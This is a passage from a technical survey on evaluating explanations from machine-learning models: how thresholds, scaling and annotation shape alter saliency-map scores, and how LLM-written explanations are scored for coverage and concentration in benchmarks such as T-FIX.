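Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

A β above 1 gives more weight to coverage, and a β below 1 gives more weight to concentration. With a cut-off of 0.10, explanation B scores higher than A at β = 2 (0.83 to 0.53), but A scores higher at β = 0.5 (0.63 to 0.56). Their scores are equal at a β of about 0.71. Because the choice of β can change the ranking, researchers should base it on how serious it is to miss relevant evidence compared with highlighting irrelevant evidence, and should set it before they see which method scores higher.

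## How cut-offs, scaling and annotation shape change the scores

Changing the cut-off, the scaling of the scores, or the shape of the human annotation (a box, an outline or a point) can change which explanation ranks highest, even though the explanations stay the same. A paper that uses a weighted F1 has to state its β, but papers often give less detail about these other choices.

### Moving the cut-off

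For "The acting was dull and flat throughout but nicely lit", four cut-offs give these results:

| Cut-off | Precision, A | Precision, B | IoU, A | IoU, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | undefined | 0.25 | 0 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.15 increases explanation B's precision from 0.50 to 1.00, because its four unmarked words all score 0.10 and are no longer selected. Explanation A has higher precision than B at 0.10, but the two tie at 0.15. B has the higher IoU until the cut-off reaches 0.20, where B selects no words and A scores higher with a single word.

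The table keeps words that score *at least* the cut-off. Code that keeps only words scoring *more than* 0.15 would give B an IoU of 0 instead of 1.00.

The same thing happens with real saliency maps. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven attribution methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, using one classifier and scaling every map to run from 0 to 1. The mean IoUs for four of them were:

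| Method | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI (scores whole regions) | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

LIME rises from fourth place to second and then first across the three cut-offs, although its own score doesn't change. Its maps probably contained only zeros and ones, so any cut-off between them gave the same result. Aksoy also says the cut-off can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points, but that figure doesn't measure a change in rankings. It comes from plain Integrated Gradients, which ranked last of the seven methods at all three cut-offs.

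A fixed cut-off can also make a field appear to progress. In weakly supervised object localisation, researchers train a classifier on image labels alone, then use its saliency maps to find the objects. Papers reported accuracy rising from 58.7% in 2016, with class activation mapping (CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM), to 60.6% and 63.0% with two later methods. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) retested them using the best cut-off for each method. On the same image collection, one averaged 0.2 points above CAM and the other 1.2 points below. The later methods spread their maps over more of the object, which can raise accuracy at a fixed cut-off without improving the map. The retest also removed other differences, such as how much annotated data each team used for tuning, so the cut-off explains only part of the change.

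Giving each method its best cut-off requires annotated images, and the resulting score is what a map *could* achieve. Another option is to select a fixed number of top-scoring parts, as *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does for classifiers of disturbances in electrical power. Aksoy computes IoU at 19 cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the curve. This avoids choosing a single cut-off, but the area still depends on the scale of the scores. If we divide explanation B's scores by the highest one, the area from 0 to 1 is 0.67. Squaring the scores raises it to 0.78, although the ranking of the words stays the same.

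Some metrics have a second cut-off, on the IoU itself. A common localisation score counts an image as correct if the predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that IoUs of 1% and 49.9% both count as zero. On a collection of bird photographs, one method scored 98.45%, which makes the problem look solved, but its IoU was only 73.12%.

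### Scaling the scores

Which words pass a cut-off of 0.15 depends on how the scores are scaled. If we divide each explanation's scores by its highest score, B's unmarked words rise from 0.10 to 0.67, so B's precision at that cut-off falls from 1.00 back to 0.50.

Scaling can matter even when there is no cut-off. Soft IoU compares scores directly with the human evidence. Let gᵢ be 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other:

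soft IoU = Σᵢ min(aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σᵢ max(aᵢ, gᵢ)

For a marked word, the smaller of the two values is its score and the larger is 1. For an unmarked word, the smaller is 0 and the larger is its score. With scores that sum to 1, explanation A therefore has

(0.70 + 0.15) / (4 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.85 / 4.15 = 0.20

The same calculation gives B 0.60/4.40, or 0.14, so A scores higher. But if we divide the scores in each explanation by its highest score, B's marked words all become 1 and its four unmarked words become 0.67. B's soft IoU is then 4/(4 + 2.67), or 0.60, while A's is 1.21/4.21, or 0.29.

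The ranking changes because soft IoU measures something different on each scale. When scores sum to 1, it depends only on the share of attribution that falls on marked words, which is higher for A. It also can't exceed 1/|G|, which is 0.25 for this review and 0.0002 for an image with 5,000 marked pixels. When each score is a fraction of the highest one, a high soft IoU requires high scores on every marked word, which B has.

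Dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change relevance mass accuracy, the pointing game result or rankings. Min-max scaling, which sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, can change relevance mass accuracy because it also subtracts the lowest score. For the earlier 10,000-pixel map with a faint background, it would raise relevance mass accuracy from 0.51 to 1.00.

Min-max scaling can also make a good map select almost the whole image. Suppose the object's pixels score 0.4, the background scores 0, and a cut-off of 0.3 is applied after scaling. If a single background pixel scores −0.3, min-max scaling raises the rest of the background to 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so every pixel except that one is selected. Dividing by the highest score instead would leave the rest of the background at 0.

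Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that this happens often enough to change rankings. They tested six localisation methods on bird photographs with each type of scaling. Hide-and-Seek, which covers random patches of the training images so that the classifier learns to use more of the object, came fourth with min-max scaling (60.6%) and first when they divided by the highest score instead (65.4%). It fell to fifth with a third type, which divides by a high percentile to limit the effect of extreme values. Using the best cut-off for each result didn't prevent these changes, because all the images share one cut-off while the scaling shifts each image by a different amount.

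Metrics that use only the pixel ranking avoid this, but they also ignore differences that a viewer would notice. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, rescaled a saliency map to produce versions ranging from broad to tightly focused, all with the same pixel ranking. They tested two ranking-based metrics, and each gave every version the same score.

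### Boxes, outlines, boundaries and points

The shape of the human evidence matters even when everyone agrees which object is relevant. Suppose an object is a disc with a radius of 20 pixels, and a saliency map selects exactly that disc. We can represent the same disc in four ways:

| Human evidence | Marked pixels (approximate) | Coverage | Concentration | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled outline | 1,257 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
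| Box around it | 1,600 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Boundary, 2 pixels wide | 251 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Point at the centre, radius 2 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A map that traced only the edge would have an IoU of 1.00 with the boundary, 0.09 with the filled outline and 0 with the point. Some attribution methods respond strongly to edges, so evaluating them against boundaries gives them an advantage.

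Comparisons between real methods can change too. In Kim and colleagues' results on the bird photographs, scored against boxes, Hide-and-Seek was 3.0 points above CAM, and CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, was 1.8 points above CAM. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, which used outlines of the birds and the same scaling, the order reversed, with CutMix 1.1 points above CAM and Hide-and-Seek only 0.5. The comparison with outlines also used a different metric, average precision, so the annotation shape may not be the only cause.

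### Testing the settings together

In a single study, *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) varied all of these settings except scaling. They describe an evaluation as a configuration with five parts: the explanation method, the shape of the human evidence, the metric, whether the metric is hard or soft, and the cut-off if it is hard. A score depends on the whole configuration, not just the explanation method.

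They used one metric from each of five families:

| Family and metric | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap: IoU | overlap of the selected set and the evidence | soft IoU, as above |
| Peak: pointing game | is the highest-scoring part in the evidence? | share of attribution on the evidence after raising scores to a power |
| Mass: energy-based pointing game | share of selected parts in the evidence | share of attribution in the evidence |
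| Leakage: background energy ratio | 1 minus the mass score | 1 minus the mass score |
| Distance: Hausdorff distance | largest gap between a part of either set and the nearest part of the other | average distance from the evidence, weighted by attribution |

The soft distance can be misleading because it can favour an explanation that misses the marked words over one that matches them exactly. In the film review, the second, fourth, sixth and seventh words are marked. Putting all the attribution on *and*, the unmarked fifth word, gives an average distance of 1.75 words, while spreading it evenly over the four marked words gives a worse average of 2.125.

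Karagoz and colleagues derived the four shapes of human evidence above automatically from the same outline. They used two synthetic datasets, one of flat shapes such as circles and squares and one of solids such as spheres and cubes, and two medical ones, BRISC2025 (brain MRI slices) and MosMed (chest CT scans). They first profiled 15 attribution methods by how scattered their maps were and how much attribution lay along the edges of the highlighted areas, then chose four with different patterns for the main comparison: Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM (which adds fine pixel detail to Grad-CAM), Integrated Gradients and Saliency (plain gradients).

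The published averages use z-scores, which measure how far a score is from the average in standard deviations, so that metrics with different units can be combined. Within each shape, these averages add up to zero across the four methods, apart from rounding, so each one shows how a method did compared with the other three. A method's "leading shape" is the one where it does best relative to the others, and it could change if a different method were added to the comparison.

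For each method, they ranked the four shapes once with soft metrics and once with hard metrics that kept the top 10% of each map. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. For Grad-CAM on the CT scans, the soft ranking was box, point, boundary, outline, and the hard ranking was point, boundary, outline, box. Four shapes make six pairs. The three pairs that include the box changed order and the other three did not, so tau is (3 − 3)/6, or 0. Tau was −1 for Guided Grad-CAM, −0.33 for Integrated Gradients and 0.67 for Saliency, and the average across all four methods was −0.17.

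| Dataset | Annotated test inputs | Average tau | Methods whose leading shape changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | 140 | 0.67 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 0.42 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Solid shapes | 210 | 0.42 | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Chest CT | 50 | −0.17 | 3 of 4 (75%) |

Some of these changes are very small. On the brain scans, Grad-CAM's leading shape changed from the box to the outline, but the two shapes had hard averages of 1.206 and 1.212.

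These taus compare shapes, whereas most researchers want to know whether the best *method* changes. The published z-scores answer that as well. The method with the highest average in each case was:

| Dataset | Metrics | Outline | Boundary | Box | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | soft | Integrated Gradients | Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| | hard | Integrated Gradients | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
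| Brain MRI | soft | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
| | hard | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Solid shapes | soft | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
| | hard | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Chest CT | soft | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| | hard | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Grad-CAM |

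Switching from soft to hard metrics changed which method scored best in 9 of the 16 cases, including all four for the brain scans, where tau was a moderate 0.42. The CT scans had the lowest tau, but their best method changed only once, so a low tau here doesn't mean that the choice of method is unstable.

Karagoz and colleagues also varied the cut-off for the hard metrics, from the top 1% of each map to the whole map. Hausdorff distance was the most sensitive, IoU and the mass metrics were in between, and the pointing game, whose formula has no cut-off, was the least sensitive. Hausdorff distance depends on the largest gap, so one stray pixel in a corner can determine the score. Part of its apparent sensitivity could also come from its units, since distances can be far above 1 and the other scores can't.

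Scores against point evidence were also more stable, but probably only because precision was always near zero and had little room to vary. A point covers 13 pixels, while the top 1% of a 224 × 224 image is about 500 pixels, so precision can't exceed about 0.03 at any of the cut-offs tested.

The study compares only four of the 15 methods, and only on images and 3D scans. Its soft and hard rankings differ partly because of the specific 10% cut-off it uses. The CT results, where the shape rankings disagree most, come from just 50 annotated scans. When the team resampled the scans, several soft rankings were noticeably less certain for this dataset than for the others.

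Karagoz and colleagues recommend matching the metric to the type of map, for example by using overlap with outlines for compact maps. This is sensible for studying a single method. When comparing methods, however, it would mean scoring each one with the metric that suits it best, so researchers should choose one set of metrics in advance and apply it to every method.

### What a paper needs to report

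Quantus' *User guidelines*, which accompany an open-source package of explanation metrics, warn that its code may differ from the original versions. Authors often don't release their code, and some omit the mathematical definition or the settings. Readers can compare scores from two papers only if both report:

- **The attribution.** How the researchers handled negative scores and combined colour channels, and whether they resized or smoothed the map.
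- **The scaling.** What they subtracted and divided by, and whether they did this for each input or for the whole dataset.
- **The cut-off.** Whether it is a score, a rank or a percentage, how the code treats ties, and which data they used to choose it. Results at several cut-offs are better than a result at one.
- **The formula.** The numerator and denominator, along with any tolerance, exponent or second cut-off.
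- **The human evidence.** Its shape, the instructions to annotators, how the researchers merged different people's marks, and the share of each input that was marked.
- **The inputs.** Which ones they left out, and what score an empty explanation receives. Aksoy's code gives an IoU of 1 when the explanation and the evidence are both empty, while other researchers drop such cases.
- **The averaging.** Whether every input, class or marked region counts equally, and how much the scores vary. In Aksoy's data, one version of Integrated Gradients was second of seven on small lesions and sixth on large ones, so the mix of sizes affects the overall ranking.
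- **The baselines.** The scores of a random explanation and, for photographs, of a blob in the centre. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, such a blob scored 48.9 on one image collection where CAM scored 62.4.

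## Measuring explanations written in words

Language models usually explain an answer in sentences. If a model explains its answer about a review by writing "The performances were boring", it doesn't score any of the review's words, so there is no selected set to compare with the words people marked. Walker and Ewetz could measure coverage of a prompt's sentences only because an attribution method had scored each one.

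Researchers who want to score a written explanation use its claims in place of the selected set, and a list of relevant facts or expert criteria in place of the marked words. They split the explanation into claims that each state one thing, match the claims to the list, and calculate two shares:

coverage = (listed facts that the explanation mentions) / (all listed facts)

concentration = (claims that match a listed fact) / (all claims)

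Suppose a language model labels the movie review "The acting was dull and flat throughout but nicely lit" as negative and explains, "The performances were boring and lifeless from start to finish. The review is short, and the script sounds weak." People have listed four facts that justify the label: the acting was dull, it was flat, it stayed that way throughout, and the only praise is for the lighting.

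| Claim | Listed fact it matches |
|---|---|
| The performances were boring | the acting was dull |
| The performances were lifeless | the acting was flat |
| This lasted from start to finish | this lasted throughout |
| The review is short | none |
| The script sounds weak | none |

The explanation mentions three of the four facts, so its coverage is 0.75. Three of its five claims match a fact, so its concentration is 0.60.

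Many papers instead report factual precision, the share of claims that the source supports. "The review is short" is true, so factual precision is 4/5 here, although the claim is irrelevant to the label. Concentration penalises irrelevant claims even when they are true, as well as false ones.

Coverage and concentration have the same numerator when an explanation consists of selected words, but they may not when it consists of claims. If the model added "The cast was tedious", that claim would match a fact the explanation already mentions, so concentration would rise to 4/6 but coverage would stay at 3/4. The two scores therefore need separate checks. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) uses one task to check each fact in an AI-written conclusion against a trusted medical review, and another to check whether the conclusion supports each fact it should contain.

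### Expert criteria in T-FIX

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) scores explanations against criteria from experts in cosmology, psychology and medicine. It has seven tasks with 100 examples each. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that being over 65 makes rapid progression more likely.

A language model, GPT-5-mini, does the scoring. It splits the explanation into claims and merges repeats. It then rejects claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction, which removes about 23% of them. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and labels each group complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). Each claim gets the highest score of any group it belongs to, and a rejected claim gets 0. The final score is the average over all n claims:

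T-FIX score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (score of claim i)

For example, suppose an explanation of a high sepsis risk makes four claims: the patient has a temperature of 39.2 °C, has a heart rate of 115, is elderly, and looks distressed. The first two satisfy a criterion that requires at least two warning signs from a standard list, so each scores 1. "Elderly" scores 0.5 because it gives no age. Distress does not appear in the records, so that claim scores 0. The explanation scores 2.5/4, or about 0.63.

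The team originally scored each claim separately. Experts pointed out that some criteria need several facts at once, so the team added the grouping step. The team also dropped a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, because nobody could explain how a 0.4 differed from a 0.6 and the model's scores varied between runs.

The T-FIX score measures a form of concentration, because it divides by the number of claims. It doesn't penalize omissions, so the sepsis explanation would score 1.0 if it gave only the temperature and heart rate. T-FIX's predecessor, *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024), scores groups of input features instead of text and divides by the number of features in the input. A feature outside every group scores 0, so leaving out part of the input lowers the score.

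Coverage would be hard to add, because the criteria apply to a whole task rather than to a single input. The politeness task has 19 criteria, including apologies, greetings and swearing, and few messages contain all of them. If only four were relevant to a message, an explanation that mentioned all four would have a coverage of just 4/19. A fair coverage score would need a separate list for each message.

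Havaldar and colleagues instead measured how evenly explanations drew on the criteria across a whole dataset. The spread was more even for politeness and emotion, where scores were high, than for gallbladder surgery and cardiac arrest, where scores were lower. Their entropy measure can also reach higher values when the list of criteria is longer, so differences in list length may explain part of this pattern.

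### How experts checked T-FIX

An AI research tool drafted each list of criteria from published literature. Ten experts (five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology) then removed wrong criteria, added missing ones, and revised the lists until they were satisfied. They left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. The drafts may have been good, but people who edit a draft are also less likely to think of what it omits than people who write their own list.

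The experts then examined 10 to 20 scored examples for each dataset and largely agreed with the automatic labels. Their objections are informative:

- For supernovae, the judge gave full marks to the claim that a decline in brightness across all wavelengths supports "Type Ia". Experts considered it partial, since many short-lived events fade in the same way.
- For politeness, the judge gave full marks to a claim that "we" showed solidarity. Experts gave it partial credit because "we" referred to an institution.
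- For cardiac arrest, experts objected to treating 30 as an "advanced age".
- For sepsis, they thought the judge sometimes evaluated warning signs separately when it should have combined them.

Numerical accuracy comes from a different group. Six PhD students in machine learning, who were also authors of the paper, checked 35 examples after training from the experts. They gave full, half or no credit at each stage:

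| Stage | Items checked | Accuracy | Agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 35 | 0.943 | 0.717 |
| Filtering and grouping | 295 | 0.871 | 0.402 |
| Scoring against criteria | 211 | 0.923 | 0.405 |

Kappa has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement. It can be low when annotators accept nearly everything, as they did here, but a kappa of about 0.4 still means they often disagreed about which of the judge's decisions were wrong.

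### T-FIX results

The team tested six models that were available in January 2026: GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a plain request for three to five sentences of explanation, the scores were:

| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the universe from maps of matter | 0.742 | 0.901 |
| Type of astronomical object from its brightness | 0.630 | 0.891 |
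| Politeness of a message | 0.827 | 0.891 |
| Emotion in a comment | 0.867 | 0.916 |
| Safe areas in gallbladder surgery | 0.538 | 0.757 |
| Cardiac arrest from an ECG | 0.315 | 0.675 |
| Sepsis risk from health records | 0.355 | 0.562 |

No model led on every task, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning didn't help consistently. These scores mostly had weak or statistically insignificant correlations with the accuracy of the models' answers, so a model that answers well doesn't necessarily cite the evidence experts would.

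Medicine looks much harder than psychology, but the judge may account for part of the gap. Experts said it scored subtle cues of politeness and emotion too generously, and those two tasks had the most uniformly high scores. For sepsis, separating warning signs that belong together would lower scores. But the team revised the medical prompts after the interviews, so this effect may no longer be large.

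GPT-5-mini also scored its own explanations, and it came first on the supernova and surgery tasks. The team repeated the scoring with two other judges on three tasks, including surgery but not supernovae, and found that the best and worst models stayed broadly the same.

### Precision and recall on motor-racing facts

An explanation consisting of one correct claim has a factual precision of 1, however much it leaves out. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, tested whether this affects comparisons between real models. The models explain racing teams' decisions rather than their own, and "faithfulness" in the title means agreement with the source data. The study therefore doesn't test whether an explanation reflects a model's reasoning.

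Each model receives Formula 1 timing data and explains a decision, such as when a driver stopped for new tyres. Fixed rules derive the relevant facts from the same data. For one driver's race, these are the number of stops, the lap of each stop, the tyre changes and the finishing position. Because the rules list every fact of these types, Santillana can calculate recall exactly relative to that list. The benchmark has 7,253 decisions from 157 races in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and the comparison used a sample of 207. A language model extracted the claims. The results in Portuguese were:

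| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

Santillana's main example is grok-4.3, which has the highest precision and the lowest F1, but by only 0.001 and 0.009. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a more convincing example. It has the lowest precision but covers far more of the facts than any other model, and it also goes from last to first in Spanish.

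In English, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and grok-4.3 had both the highest precision (0.897 and 0.878) and the highest F1 (0.805 and 0.858). A content filter blocked 71 of the English inputs for grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so the English scores don't all come from the same questions. The weather forecasts that Santillana used as a second test support the general point. On the English forecasts, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision of five models (0.864) but the highest recall (0.850), while the most precise model had a recall of only 0.508.

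A model can reach high recall without writing longer explanations. Santillana trained small models on template explanations that state the key facts. One with about a billion parameters made 5.6 claims per English explanation and reached a recall of 0.968, while GPT-5.5 made 5.9 and reached 0.528. The small model had learned which facts the templates contain, and may do much worse on questions that don't fit the templates.

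Santillana also explicitly asked five models to state every fact the data supported. Average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and grok-4.3's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Santillana concludes that the original prompt didn't cause the low recall. But such a large drop is odd after a request for more facts, and a scoring fault could also produce it. Santillana reports elsewhere in the paper that failed claim extractions could count as zeros, which reversed one ranking until a re-run.

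### Coverage of words from a linear classifier

In *Framework for Machine Evaluation of Reasoning Completeness in Large Language Models*, Patil (2025) measured coverage against words chosen by a model instead of by people. Patil trained two linear classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine, which give each word or two-word phrase a positive weight if it supports a label and a negative weight if it contradicts it. For each text, Patil used the five most influential features as the reference.

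DeepSeek-R1 then labelled the same texts and explained its answers. Coverage is the share of reference words that appear in the explanation. With logistic regression and matching by word, the averages were:

| Dataset | Supporting words, answer right / wrong | Contradicting words, answer right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.515 / 0.302 | 0.120 / 0.211 |
| News articles | 0.534 / 0.472 | 0.154 / 0.247 |
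| Film reviews | 0.277 / 0.212 | 0.130 / 0.198 |

Patil calls this pattern support–contra asymmetry. It also appeared with the support vector machine and with three or seven reference words instead of five.

The result for wrong answers is hard to interpret because Patil sometimes describes contradicting words as evidence against the predicted label and sometimes as evidence against the true label. When the model is wrong, a word that counts against its prediction can support the true label, so the two descriptions can have opposite meanings.

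The reference words came from other classifiers, so covering them does not show that people would find the explanation relevant or that DeepSeek-R1 used those words. Patil tested whether the model used them by removing words from the news articles. Accuracy was 85.37% without randomly chosen words, 84.75% without the supporting words and 87.68% without the contradicting words. The contradicting words clearly affected the model, but removing the supporting words changed accuracy little. Compared with random removal, removing the supporting words made 276 correct answers wrong and 230 wrong answers correct.

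The method has no measure of concentration. An explanation that copied the whole article would have perfect coverage of both supporting and contradicting words.

### Paraphrase

The example explanation contains none of the four words that people marked in the film review. Matching by word would give it a coverage of 0, although it expresses three of the four facts.

In an earlier version of the study, Patil also accepted words with a small edit distance, the number of letters that must be changed, added or removed to turn one word into another. Coverage of supporting words in correctly labelled encyclopedia entries rose from 0.52 to 0.61, which Patil attributed partly to paraphrase. But edit distance compares spelling rather than meaning, so *dull* is one letter away from *full* and six away from its synonym *boring*.

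A language model can match meanings instead. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) is a benchmark of how complete answers are. Its instructions for the judge rule out literal string matching and include a "partially meets" verdict between "meets" and "missing". That verdict suits a vague claim such as "the acting was bad", which partly conveys *dull* and *flat* without using either word. The score then depends on how much credit researchers give for a partial match.

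### Splitting the claims differently

The example explanation has five claims because "boring", "lifeless" and "from start to finish" each count separately. If the splitter kept the first sentence whole, there would be three claims and only one would match. Concentration would fall from 3/5 to 1/3 while coverage stayed at 3/4, even though both ways of splitting are faithful to the explanation.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that FActScore, a widely used measure of factual precision, changes with the method used to split text into claims, and that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the splits are better. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a common error in which the checker accepts an overly large claim after finding evidence for only part of it. For example, "The acting was dull and the script was weak" could be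 marked as fully supported when there is evidence only about the acting. Smaller claims aren't always better, though, because the best size depends on the model that checks them, according to research summarised in *CREDENCE* (2026).

Hand checks of claim splitting usually find few problems. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors examined 410 claims and found one that misstated the original text and 13 that made no sense without context. In *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, 11 of 120 splits had problems, and correcting them changed the scores by an average of 0.006 over all 120. These checks mainly catch bad splits and don't show how much a score would change if the text were split in a different but equally acceptable way.

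### Errors by automatic judges

A judge's accuracy on an easy task is a poor guide to its accuracy on a hard one. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025), a language model classified answers by whether they were consistent with a known correct answer. In a check of 100 decisions, its precision was 98.89% and its recall was 100%. Deciding whether a claim about an ECG fully captures a cardiologist's criterion requires much more judgement.

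Even symmetrical errors distort coverage. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true matches and wrongly accepts 10% of non-matches. Then, on average,

measured coverage = 0.9 × true coverage + 0.1 × (1 − true coverage)

Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of the criteria an explanation mentions and 10% of those it doesn't. On average, it will measure a true coverage of 0.80 as 0.74 and 0.20 as 0.26, so the difference between a good explanation and a poor one shrinks from 0.60 to 0.48. False matches are more of a problem with long lists of criteria. If an explanation mentions two of 20 criteria, the judge will find 3.6 on average, and half of those will be errors.

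Agreement between two automatic systems is weak evidence that either is accurate, since both can make the same mistake. Santillana rescored the racing explanations using claims extracted by DeepSeek-V3.2, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. But in a comparison with simple text-matching rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an English precision of 0.901 with the language-model extractor, while its precision in the main results is 0.824. That difference is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst models in the main English results. Santillana leaves comparison with human judges to future work.

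### Incomplete lists

A fact missing from the list can raise or lower coverage. If the list for the film review omitted the praise for the lighting, which the explanation doesn't mention, coverage would rise from 3/4 to 3/3. If it omitted "throughout" instead, coverage would fall to 2/3 and concentration to 2/5, because a good claim would no longer match anything on the list. Similarly, a model that cites a valid sign of sepsis gets no credit for it in T-FIX if the experts didn't list it.

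For open questions, nobody can write down every relevant fact. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, describe an earlier method that estimated how many facts an answer should contain from the median number of claims that a group of models made. An answer's recall then depends on how much other models wrote. Jafari and colleagues instead extract facts from retrieved documents and have a language model rate each one's importance:

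weighted coverage = (importance of the facts mentioned) / (importance of all listed facts)

If the first two facts about the film review have an importance of 1 and the other two have 0.5, the example's coverage rises from 0.75 to 2.5/3, or 0.83. Weighting facts by importance lowers the penalty for minor omissions, but it can't account for facts that the search didn't find.

Incomplete documents affect precision too. When six models wrote biographies, the highest precision was 14.1% and the highest recall was 10.9%. The most common verdict on a claim was "not supported", which means only that the retrieved passages didn't confirm it, so some of those claims may have been true.

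The racing list is complete only for the types of fact that Santillana's rules cover. In one case, a model identified an unnamed teammate in the data as Verstappen and said the episode had helped him in the title fight. Neither detail was in the data, but the explanation still had perfect precision because the extractor doesn't extract claims of those types.

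## Testing the scores against human judgement

Researchers can calculate coverage and concentration without showing the explanation to anyone. To find out whether a high score means that an explanation is any good for people, they have to compare it with something people do. There are four main options:

| What people do | What they answer in the film review example |
|---|---|
| Rate an explanation | How good is explanation A, from 1 to 10? |
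| Choose between explanations | Which is better, A or B? |
| Predict the model | You have studied explanations of other reviews. What will the classifier say about this one? |
| Work with the model | The classifier says this review is negative, and here is its explanation. Is it right? |

The four can give different results. A person might rate explanations A and B both 7 out of 10 and still choose A every time. If the classifier labels every review containing *but* as negative, explanations that highlight only *but* would probably get poor ratings, yet people who had seen a few of them could predict the classifier's labels very well.

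Agreement with an annotation differs from all four of these measures, so using it to stand in for any of them requires an assumption. For ratings and choices, the assumption is that people like explanations that highlight what they would have marked. For predicting the model, it is that the model uses the evidence people marked. For working with the model, it is that the highlights show people something they would otherwise miss, but someone who can already see a dog gains little from a map of where it is. The expert checks in T-FIX don't test these assumptions, because those experts judged whether the scoring followed their criteria.

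### Correlations across a few methods

A common way to test a metric is to give each explanation method a metric score and a human score, then correlate the two. Each method is then one data point, however many people took part. Three methods have six possible orders, so a metric that ranks them at random will match the human order one time in six. With six methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. An observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9.

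Methods also differ in several ways at once. If Grad-CAM has a higher IoU than plain gradients and people prefer it, they may be responding to the better overlap or just to the smoother picture.

Correlating scores with human performance across images, one method at a time, gives more data points and removes the differences between methods. But this tests whether people do better on the images where a method's map scores well, and a metric could fail that test and still identify the better of two methods.

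### Ratings

*Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) compared overlap scores with ratings image by image. Ten people marked the areas of each image that best explained the object in it. The researchers merged these marks into a graded mask, which gives more weight to areas more people chose, such as an animal's face.

The test used Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. Each map's score was 1 minus its average pixel-by-pixel difference from the mask, which required no cut-off. Another 200 people each rated ten maps from 1 to 10 for how well the AI was explaining the object, giving about 20 ratings per map.

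The ratings correlated at 0.428 with scores against the graded masks and at 0.268 with scores against plain outlines of the animals. The scores therefore account for about 18% and 7% of the variation in ratings, respectively. The two sets of scores were so closely related (r = 0.896) that the gap between the correlations is unlikely to be chance, so the graded masks seem to be the better reference here. However, the printed p-values look wrong, because the stronger correlation has the larger p-value.

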